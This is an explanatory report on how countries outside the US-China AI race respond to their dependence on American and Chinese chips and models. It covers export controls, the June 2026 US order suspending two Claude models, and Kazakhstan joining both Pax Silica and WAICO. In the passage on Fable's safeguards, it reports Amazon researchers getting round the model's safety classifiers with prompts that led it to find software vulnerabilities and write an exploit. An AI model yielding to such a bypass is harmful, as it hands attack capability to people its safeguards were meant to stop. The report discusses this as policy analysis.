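# How countries outside the US-China AI race respond to it

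## What excluded powers lack and what choices they have

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Other countries use those models, buy the chips that run them, or both, and so depend on suppliers that answer to the US or Chinese government. The excluded powers are the dependent countries that are rich, populous or heavily armed, including the Gulf monarchies, India, the European Union and Russia. They all have money, engineers or energy to put into AI, but no frontier developer. Their responses affect how widely AI capabilities spread and who gets computing power, and may determine whether the United States and China could enforce a safety agreement.

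Policy papers usually call such countries "middle powers", a term that seldom covers Russia. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places a jurisdiction outside the race if no developer headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. France and Canada are the borderline cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models that probably fall below that threshold.

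### What it takes to build a frontier model

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes how developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to compress the information in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Each stage uses compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the run that produces the released model is only the last step. Companies first spend heavily on experiments, generating synthetic data and models that they never release. A government that budgets for a single training run will therefore underestimate the cost.

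The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. The American company Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China's main alternative is Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, Epoch AI calculates that its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. A country that turns from Nvidia to Huawei must also wait behind China's own data centres for chips.

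The need for electricity and the need for capital go together, because most of the money buys data centres. Epoch AI estimates that one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, draws about 1.1 gigawatts, holds the equivalent of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $35 billion. It was the largest known AI data centre until SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee overtook it. The record power capacity for a single site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Five American companies will spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no coalition of middle powers can approach such sums.

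AI researchers are less concentrated. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but Stanford HAI finds that the number of researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89 percent since 2017. China leads in the volume and citation share of AI publications, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per capita. Countries outside the race struggle to keep the companies their researchers start. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for just over $500 million, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, now considers the sale a major strategic loss for the UK.

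Countries differ least in their access to data, because developers everywhere draw on much the same public text. Some leading researchers think the best of it is already used up. Careful selection can make up for some of the shortage. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open American model that matches the far larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks through better curation. Factory and machine data are less evenly shared. Japan and South Korea have decades of it, so Brookings sees their best opening in robotics and industrial AI.

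The consultancy BCG (2026) has compared the leading countries' inputs. The table sets some of its figures beside others.

| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | over 50 GW | 31 GW | EU: 12 GW | BCG |
| Capital spending by top technology companies, 2025 | over $400 billion | $63 billion | – | BCG |
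| Private AI investment, 2025 | about $286 billion | $12.4 billion | – | Brookings |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea: 5; Europe: 2 | Stanford HAI |

The capacity figures in the table cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work, and China's investment figure leaves out much state-directed funding. The model counts come from a database whose editors choose the entries by hand. Even so, China produced 30 notable models with about a seventh of the American share of compute, so a country can get close to the frontier with far less hardware than the leader has, though not with almost none. The writer Dror Poleg, working from Epoch AI's database, finds that the US and China account for nearly all estimated training compute for frontier models.

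### What suppliers can withhold

Governments withhold chips through export controls, which require official permission before a technology goes to a foreign country or person. The United States is in the strongest position to do this because Nvidia is American and US rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology. In 2025 the US government required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision. Other countries also hold chokepoints, which are steps in the supply chain so concentrated that the holder can deny them to everyone else. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory. A chip embargo works slowly because processors already in a country's data centres keep running, but the damage grows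 as the country misses newer generations.

Access to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers and takes requests over the internet, can end within hours. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025 in this way. The developer can close an account, and its government can order it to. A US directive of June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company had to suspend both models for everyone. Renting chips from a foreign cloud company carries the same risk.

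Weights are the trained parameters of a model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can take the copies back. Only future releases can be withheld, because the developer may keep them private or a government may forbid their publication. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so their decisions, and Beijing's, matter at least as much. Running a model also requires chips, though not always many. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

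The general theory comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. The paper argues that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can then use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

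The theory distinguishes fairly clearly between the three dependencies in AI. A buyer of chips is exposed to the chokepoint effect. A user of hosted models is exposed to both effects, because the provider receives every request and may have to give its government the data it holds. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights is largely free of both until they need a newer model.

Farrell and Newman also stressed that a state needs legal authority over the hub and the institutions to use it, which helps to explain why European and Asian chokepoints have given their holders so little leverage. ASML is in the Netherlands, but its machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a say in where they go. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their positions to apply pressure at all, because doing so would invite confrontation with the United States. The advice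 is prudent, but Washington has less reason to bargain over the supply if it knows nobody will interrupt it.

### The frontier premium

If published weights are the one thing that suppliers cannot take back, it matters how much worse they are than the best hosted models. The frontier premium is the gap in usefulness between the best models and those that are cheap or freely available. Analysts usually measure it by how long ago a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used this method and found on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

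Open models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives four to seven months for two slightly different models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

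The headline figure of three months may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. One likely explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. The comparison also leaves out models that the public cannot use. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model so that the US government and selected companies could prepare for its hacking abilities. For a time, they were further ahead of everyone else than any public ranking showed.

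A model's lag in months is only a rough guide to its usefulness. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that closed models are worth their higher price on longer work. According to BCG, China's top model, Kimi K2.6, cost $1.71 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge) in May 2026, against $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newsletter Interconnects says customers still pay for the best closed models because these keep making more valuable tasks possible, and open models then take months to catch up.

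How much a country gains from having the newest AI systems depends on what it uses them for. A ministry that wants its forms translated loses almost nothing by running a downloaded model. For a power company defending its network against attackers who have the newest systems, being six months behind may matter a great deal. A government that expects mostly uses like translation can therefore refuse a superpower's conditions without losing much, while one that worries about defending its networks has a reason to accept them.

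### Four ways to respond

Hedging is a term from the study of states caught between larger ones. *Meeting the China Challenge* (Goh, 2005), which covers Southeast Asia, uses it for the strategies of governments that cannot decide on a simpler course, such as opposing a great power, joining it or staying neutral. In AI, a country hedges when it keeps ties with both superpowers so that neither can cut it off completely. This is easier with models than with chips. Most software written for Nvidia's chips needs rewriting to run on Huawei's, and BCG expects the two systems to diverge further, so a country that buys both pays for much of the engineering twice.

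Siding with a bloc means accepting one superpower's technology and conditions in return for access. Policy papers often call this "alignment", which in AI also means making models behave as their developers intend. Glenn Snyder (1984) described the two dangers any ally faces, being abandoned by its partner and being dragged into its partner's quarrels. A country that depends on American chips runs both risks, since Washington may tighten the terms of supply or demand that the country stop dealing with China. Both superpowers now have groups that other countries can join, the American-led Pax Silica and the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization.

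Chatham House takes sovereign AI to mean a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, which almost any national strategy could satisfy. By a stricter test, a country has sovereign AI only if it could keep using its models, data centres or chips after foreign suppliers withdrew. Japan's Noetra project would give the country sovereign models by this test, but not a sovereign supply of chips. Its 44 investors are paying for Japanese models for robots and industry, which Japan would keep whatever happened abroad. But the project plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which Brookings notes leaves the computing side under US jurisdiction.

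The remaining option for excluded powers is to spoil what the others are doing. Stephen Stedman introduced the idea in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), a study of how civil wars end. His spoilers are leaders and factions who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Some have limited demands, and mediators can satisfy them with concessions. "Total" spoilers will accept nothing less than complete power. Stedman also distinguished factions that sign an agreement and then betray it from those outside it, and excluded powers would mostly be outsiders. The concept has to be broader for AI, because the arrangement under attack may be a set of export controls or a supply partnership as well as a peace, and a spoiler may undermine it by supplying the parties it restricts.

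Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026) offers governments a different list of options: specialise, align, share or hedge. Specialising means becoming indispensable at one point in the supply chain, as the Netherlands did with ASML and Taiwan with TSMC. This takes large investments and a good guess about which part of the chain will matter in ten years. Aligning means siding with a bloc, which the paper calls a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. Sharing means pooling money, rules and bargaining power with other countries. The EU has gone furthest in this, though its members still rely overwhelmingly on American cloud companies.

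Chatham House defines the fourth strategy, hedging, more broadly than usual, as assembling a country's AI from several foreign and domestic suppliers. Its example is Japan, which combines Nvidia chips and American cloud services with Japanese models. By Goh's standard this is hardly hedging, because every foreign supplier in the example is American and Washington could stop them all from supplying Japan at once. Specialising and sharing are best understood as ways of gaining leverage, which a country can then use whether it sides with a bloc, hedges or builds its own systems. The paper leaves out spoiling, naturally enough, because it advises governments that want a say in how the world runs AI. Its four strategies therefore cannot describe every excluded power's behaviour.

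### Is there a race at all?

Some scholars object that the two-player race is largely an American story. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a race narrative that has taken hold in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project-scale programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as capable people, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who are working on everything from chips to applications.

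Chinese spending fits this account. BCG finds that China is not committing a share of its economy to frontier AI comparable to America's. China's "AI+" programme instead aims for AI-enabled devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027. The American urgency rests on the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. A government that does not share the belief has much less reason to hurry.

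Some Chinese companies are competing regardless of their government's plans. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba beside Meta among the established firms that openly aim for superintelligence, and one Chinese laboratory trails the public frontier by 93 days. China's lower spending may reflect different aims, but China is also under export controls, and its domestic chipmaker produces a small fraction of Nvidia's output, so it could not match US spending even if it wanted to. One side can also start a race, and Rendall and colleagues themselves warn Washington against provoking one.

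The objection is persuasive about Beijing's official aims. It does less to change the position of excluded powers, which are dependent because chips and models come from a few suppliers that are willing to withhold them. It matters more for what China is likely to offer them. A government that cares most about putting AI to use has good reason to let its companies sell cheap models and publish their weights abroad, and as long as it does, other countries have an alternative to American terms. If Beijing came to believe it was in a race for superintelligence, it would have a reason to keep its best models at home.

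## The US order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone the same evening. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Before the order, the risk that Washington would cut its allies off from hosted models had been mostly theoretical.

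### Who had access before the order

Anthropic had kept the first Mythos model from the public since April, but gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers find them. By early June, the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India among those countries.

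The Canadian government signed up for access to Mythos on 2 June, and the Japanese government and several financial institutions had access by 5 June, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the US order ended that offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

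Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to Glasswing partners.

### The shutdown

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, explains that a nationality rule is impractical on a shared cloud service.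 Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in America.

The shutdown took hours, but users lost less than the headlines suggested, since all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work. The model had been public for only three days, though, so few of them can have depended on it heavily. The Glasswing partners had more to lose, since they were trying to fix their software before attackers acquired similarly capable models.

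### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause of the order was a finding by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This bypass, known as a jailbreak, worried officials because a user who removed all of Fable's safeguards would in effect have Mythos.

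A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July, testifying that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

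Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also write the one exploit involved, according to the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds.

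If those test results are right, the Amazon finding was a weak reason for a worldwide recall, since Chinese intelligence could have done the same work with a Chinese model. The results are less reassuring about the broader worry, because Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. But a company can switch off a hosted model when that happens, as Anthropic had just shown.

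### How an export control reached a hosted model

Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country. US rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country, so a company may need a licence to show a controlled chip design to a foreign engineer in California. Lutnick's letter applied both rules to the Claude models, so it could cover both a customer in London and a foreign researcher at Anthropic's headquarters.

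The letter was an "is-informed" notice, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no precedent for one that covered every foreigner.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Canada is not one of those countries, so the regulation is an odd basis for keeping the models from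 Canadians.

It is also doubtful that a company exports anything when a foreigner uses a model on its servers. The user receives an answer but never gets the weights or the code. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill now before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Commerce might respond that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. But the possibility of laborious copying has not counted as an export before. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

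Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order a week later. Foreign users had stayed cut off until then despite the order's weak legal basis, because Anthropic would not risk prosecution to test it. Farrell and Newman argued that a state needs legal authority over a hub to use it as a weapon, but in this case doubtful authority was enough.

### Why allies got no exemption

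The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of special treatment. The EU lobbied for an exemption too. American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the order for everyone than to exempt individual countries, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

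The order's design helps explain the refusal. Officials feared a bypass that any user could try, and a hostile intelligence officer could open an account in London as easily as anywhere else. Exempting British citizens would also have required nationality checks that Anthropic could not perform. The procedure probably did not help allies either. Kessler told the committee that is-informed letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, so the State Department, which handles relations with allies, had no guaranteed say.

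Leaders of the G7, the group of seven wealthy democracies, met in France that week and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. These partners might be countries or companies, according to diplomats who spoke to Rose, Rinke and Payne in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. President Macron pressed for European access. On 26 June, Washington made exceptions only for American organisations. A second letter from Lutnick let selected companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It also covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an American power company could have regained access while the French government was still asking for it. The exceptions applied to over 100 organisations, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

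### What came back and what stayed restricted

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, less than three weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised US officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

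Mythos 5 came back more slowly for foreigners. Anthropic restored it to American organisations first and had to coordinate with the government before extending it to partners abroad. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing it only in September, after months of talks, and still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In November, Mythos 5.2 was available only to vetted organisations. Most of this restriction is Anthropic's own policy, since it had never offered a Mythos model to the public. A foreign agency that wants the strongest hacking model now needs the company's approval, and Washington could still object.

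### The limits on GPT-5.6

While the Claude order was still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave a preview to about 20 government-approved companies. It described the arrangement as a short-term step and said it did not want future releases to work this way. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after more government testing.

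The limits applied to Americans and foreigners alike, and OpenAI had received a request, not an order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had approved the launch, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". An executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing of new models. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product for two weeks, and Kessler later told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

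Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, sees these two cases as the start of a system in which Washington decides who may use the best models, and expects tighter restrictions if AI progress accelerates. The quick reversals are some evidence against this. Cutting off a widely sold model harms American customers and investors as well as foreigners, and the Americans have more influence in Washington. A model that was never released to the public, such as Mythos, is easier to withhold, and foreigners waited longest to get Mythos back.

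### How four allies responded

Within two days of the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". His government had launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June, which includes a national supercomputer and computing infrastructure under Canadian control, so the order gave him an argument for a policy he already had. Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, reports that other Canadians called for guaranteed access to foreign models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call", though Cohere stands to gain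 if customers look for an alternative to American models.

South Korea strengthened its ties with Anthropic while it discussed how to depend on the company less. Its science ministry had obtained Mythos through the national internet security agency, and Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom were Glasswing partners. On 15 June the ministry was still confirming the facts. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* predicted that the government would speed up its existing project to build a Korean foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. Some experts urged Seoul to use its position in the chip supply chain as leverage. That same week, the ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic to test models in Korean and exchange information about cyber threats.

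Japan's government seems to have protested little in public. A draft revision of its AI Basic Plan, released a week after the order, names Mythos, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions. Japan's Digital Agency is also testing Japanese models on a Japanese cloud, but says this is mainly because the country needs systems suited to its language and culture. Neither Japan nor South Korea left Pax Silica. Brookings argues that such countries stay in American-led groups despite growing distrust because they have not built one of their own.

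Britain asked for an exemption and had few alternatives when it was refused. In the House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 16 June, a minister cited £1.6 billion that the government had already announced, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for AI hardware. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a British model that would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A model at that price would be far behind the frontier but could still handle routine government work. The minister promised only to raise the idea with her department. She preferred to develop technologies, especially AI chips, "that no one else can do without", to give Britain bargaining power.

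Britain's AI Security Institute was already an asset that American developers valued, and it had tested both Claude models before their release, but Britain still got no exemption from the order. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute concluded that any British strategy relying on the security institute for more than two years "is unserious". Losing early access would also matter for a safety agreement between the superpowers, because an outside institute can help check a model's capabilities only if it is allowed to test the model.

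## Kazakhstan joins both the American and the Chinese bloc

On 25 June 2026, while the US order against the two Claude models was still in force, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led group of countries cooperating on AI and chip supply chains. Three weeks later it became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated and hosts in Shanghai. By late October no other country had joined both, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI.

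### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a short, non-binding declaration. Governments that sign the *Pax Silica Declaration* "encourage" partnerships on everything from refining minerals to frontier models, "seek" to build trusted data networks, and "intend" to cooperate more closely on economic and national security. They also acknowledge the importance of helping each other enforce policies that protect sensitive technology. In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, so Kazakhstan gained no right to buy American chips. The declaration does not mention China, and it contains no rule about joining other groups and no procedure for expelling a member.

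In June, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Kazakhstan signed this too. Estonia signed the AI statement but joined Pax Silica only as an observer, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

*Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (Government of Kazakhstan, 2026) lists among the members close American allies such as Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom, as well as India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The European Commission signed for the EU on the same day as Kazakhstan. RUSI counts 25 signatories, including Italy, which joined in July.

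Pax Silica has produced few projects so far. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of this Congress has appropriated or the department has spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to check cargo, beginning in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money by mid-November. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which is sympathetic to the initiative, urges Washington to announce concrete investments by the initiative's first anniversary.

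### What the WAICO agreement sets up

WAICO is more formal, at least on paper. The agreement of 16 July 2026 creates an independent intergovernmental organisation to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It will mainly harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance in August.

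Of the 29 founders, 12 are in Asia and 10 are in Africa, according to Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026). The others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37 members. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

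Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) describes maps of a "new Cold War" that spread online in August, with Pax Silica's members in blue and WAICO's in red. The maps exaggerate the division. Together the two groups have about 60 members, so roughly two-thirds of the world's countries belong to neither, and those that have joined have promised little.

Kazakhstan's legal summary of the WAICO agreement lists the agreement's purposes as civilian cooperation, narrowing technological gaps and developing common approaches to governance, standards and safety. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) points out that the summary mentions no commitments on sharing data, access to computing, government purchasing or controlled technology. On this evidence, Kazakhstan has made no promise to China that conflicts with its promises to the United States. A conflict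 could still arise, for example if WAICO adopted safety standards stricter than the light regulation that Kazakhstan endorsed in Washington. The United States is not a member of WAICO, so any standards WAICO sets would bind only one of the two countries that build frontier models.

### What Kazakhstan offers and what it has received

Kazakhstan earns about half of its export income from oil, and its governments have promised for decades to diversify. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev set up an AI council in May 2025 and an AI ministry that September. According to RUSI, the effort aims to make the state and the economy run better and to create a new export industry. Kazakhstan makes none of the core technology, so it has to trade for it.

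Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity to trade. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia. It also produces beryllium, tantalum, copper and titanium. So far it only plans to produce gallium, a metal used in some chips, at a plant that would make 15 tonnes a year. An American company, Cove Capital, has agreed to build a $1.1 billion tungsten plant with the government, according to the IEA's *US-Kazakhstan Memorandum of Understanding on Critical Minerals Cooperation*, but that deal predates Kazakhstan's entry into Pax Silica. The country's cheap electricity is attractive because data centres have become politically contentious in the United States.

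The largest American project is a "data center valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. The AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, says the site will run 100,000 Nvidia processors and cost $10 billion. Construction has begun, but only 186 megawatts are planned for 2027, about a sixth of what Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana draws. Kazakhstan already uses American AI technology. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and its two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, build on weights that Meta published.

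Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials cited in ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). This figure covers the whole economy, and China spent the money before Kazakhstan joined either group. The Ekibastuz figure is a planned amount, mostly for future years. The two figures, which press reports tend to set side by side, show that both superpowers want to do business in Kazakhstan, but not that joining both groups benefited the country.

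Kazakhstan may have gained more in standing. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Tokayev sat beside the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and spoke second, ahead of the UN Secretary-General. He opened in Mandarin and said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. His government had joined the American group three weeks earlier. Kazakhstan has long kept working relations with rival powers, a foreign policy it calls "multi-vector".

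### Washington's warning and Beijing's answer

On 14 August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote in the draft, according to the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The draft, which did not name China, described Pax Silica as a commitment that a country could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Since Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups, most of the addressees had no second membership to give up, and the letter would mainly have discouraged them from joining a second group.

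The department refused to comment on the leak, but in October it publicly took a similar position, telling the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica "while substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing ...". This is softer than the draft, which ruled out WAICO membership itself. A country that signed the WAICO agreement and then did little with it might pass the October test. The department has not explained what "substantively" means, so it can decide case by case.

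China's embassy in Washington answered in August that it opposed politicising trade and technology, and in October that "AI should not be owned by major countries". Beijing has not publicly asked WAICO's members to leave Pax Silica. Kyle Chan, the Brookings specialist, told the Associated Press that the two governments sound different mainly because China still has to win over countries to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has a network of allies. He thinks this gives power to "swing countries".

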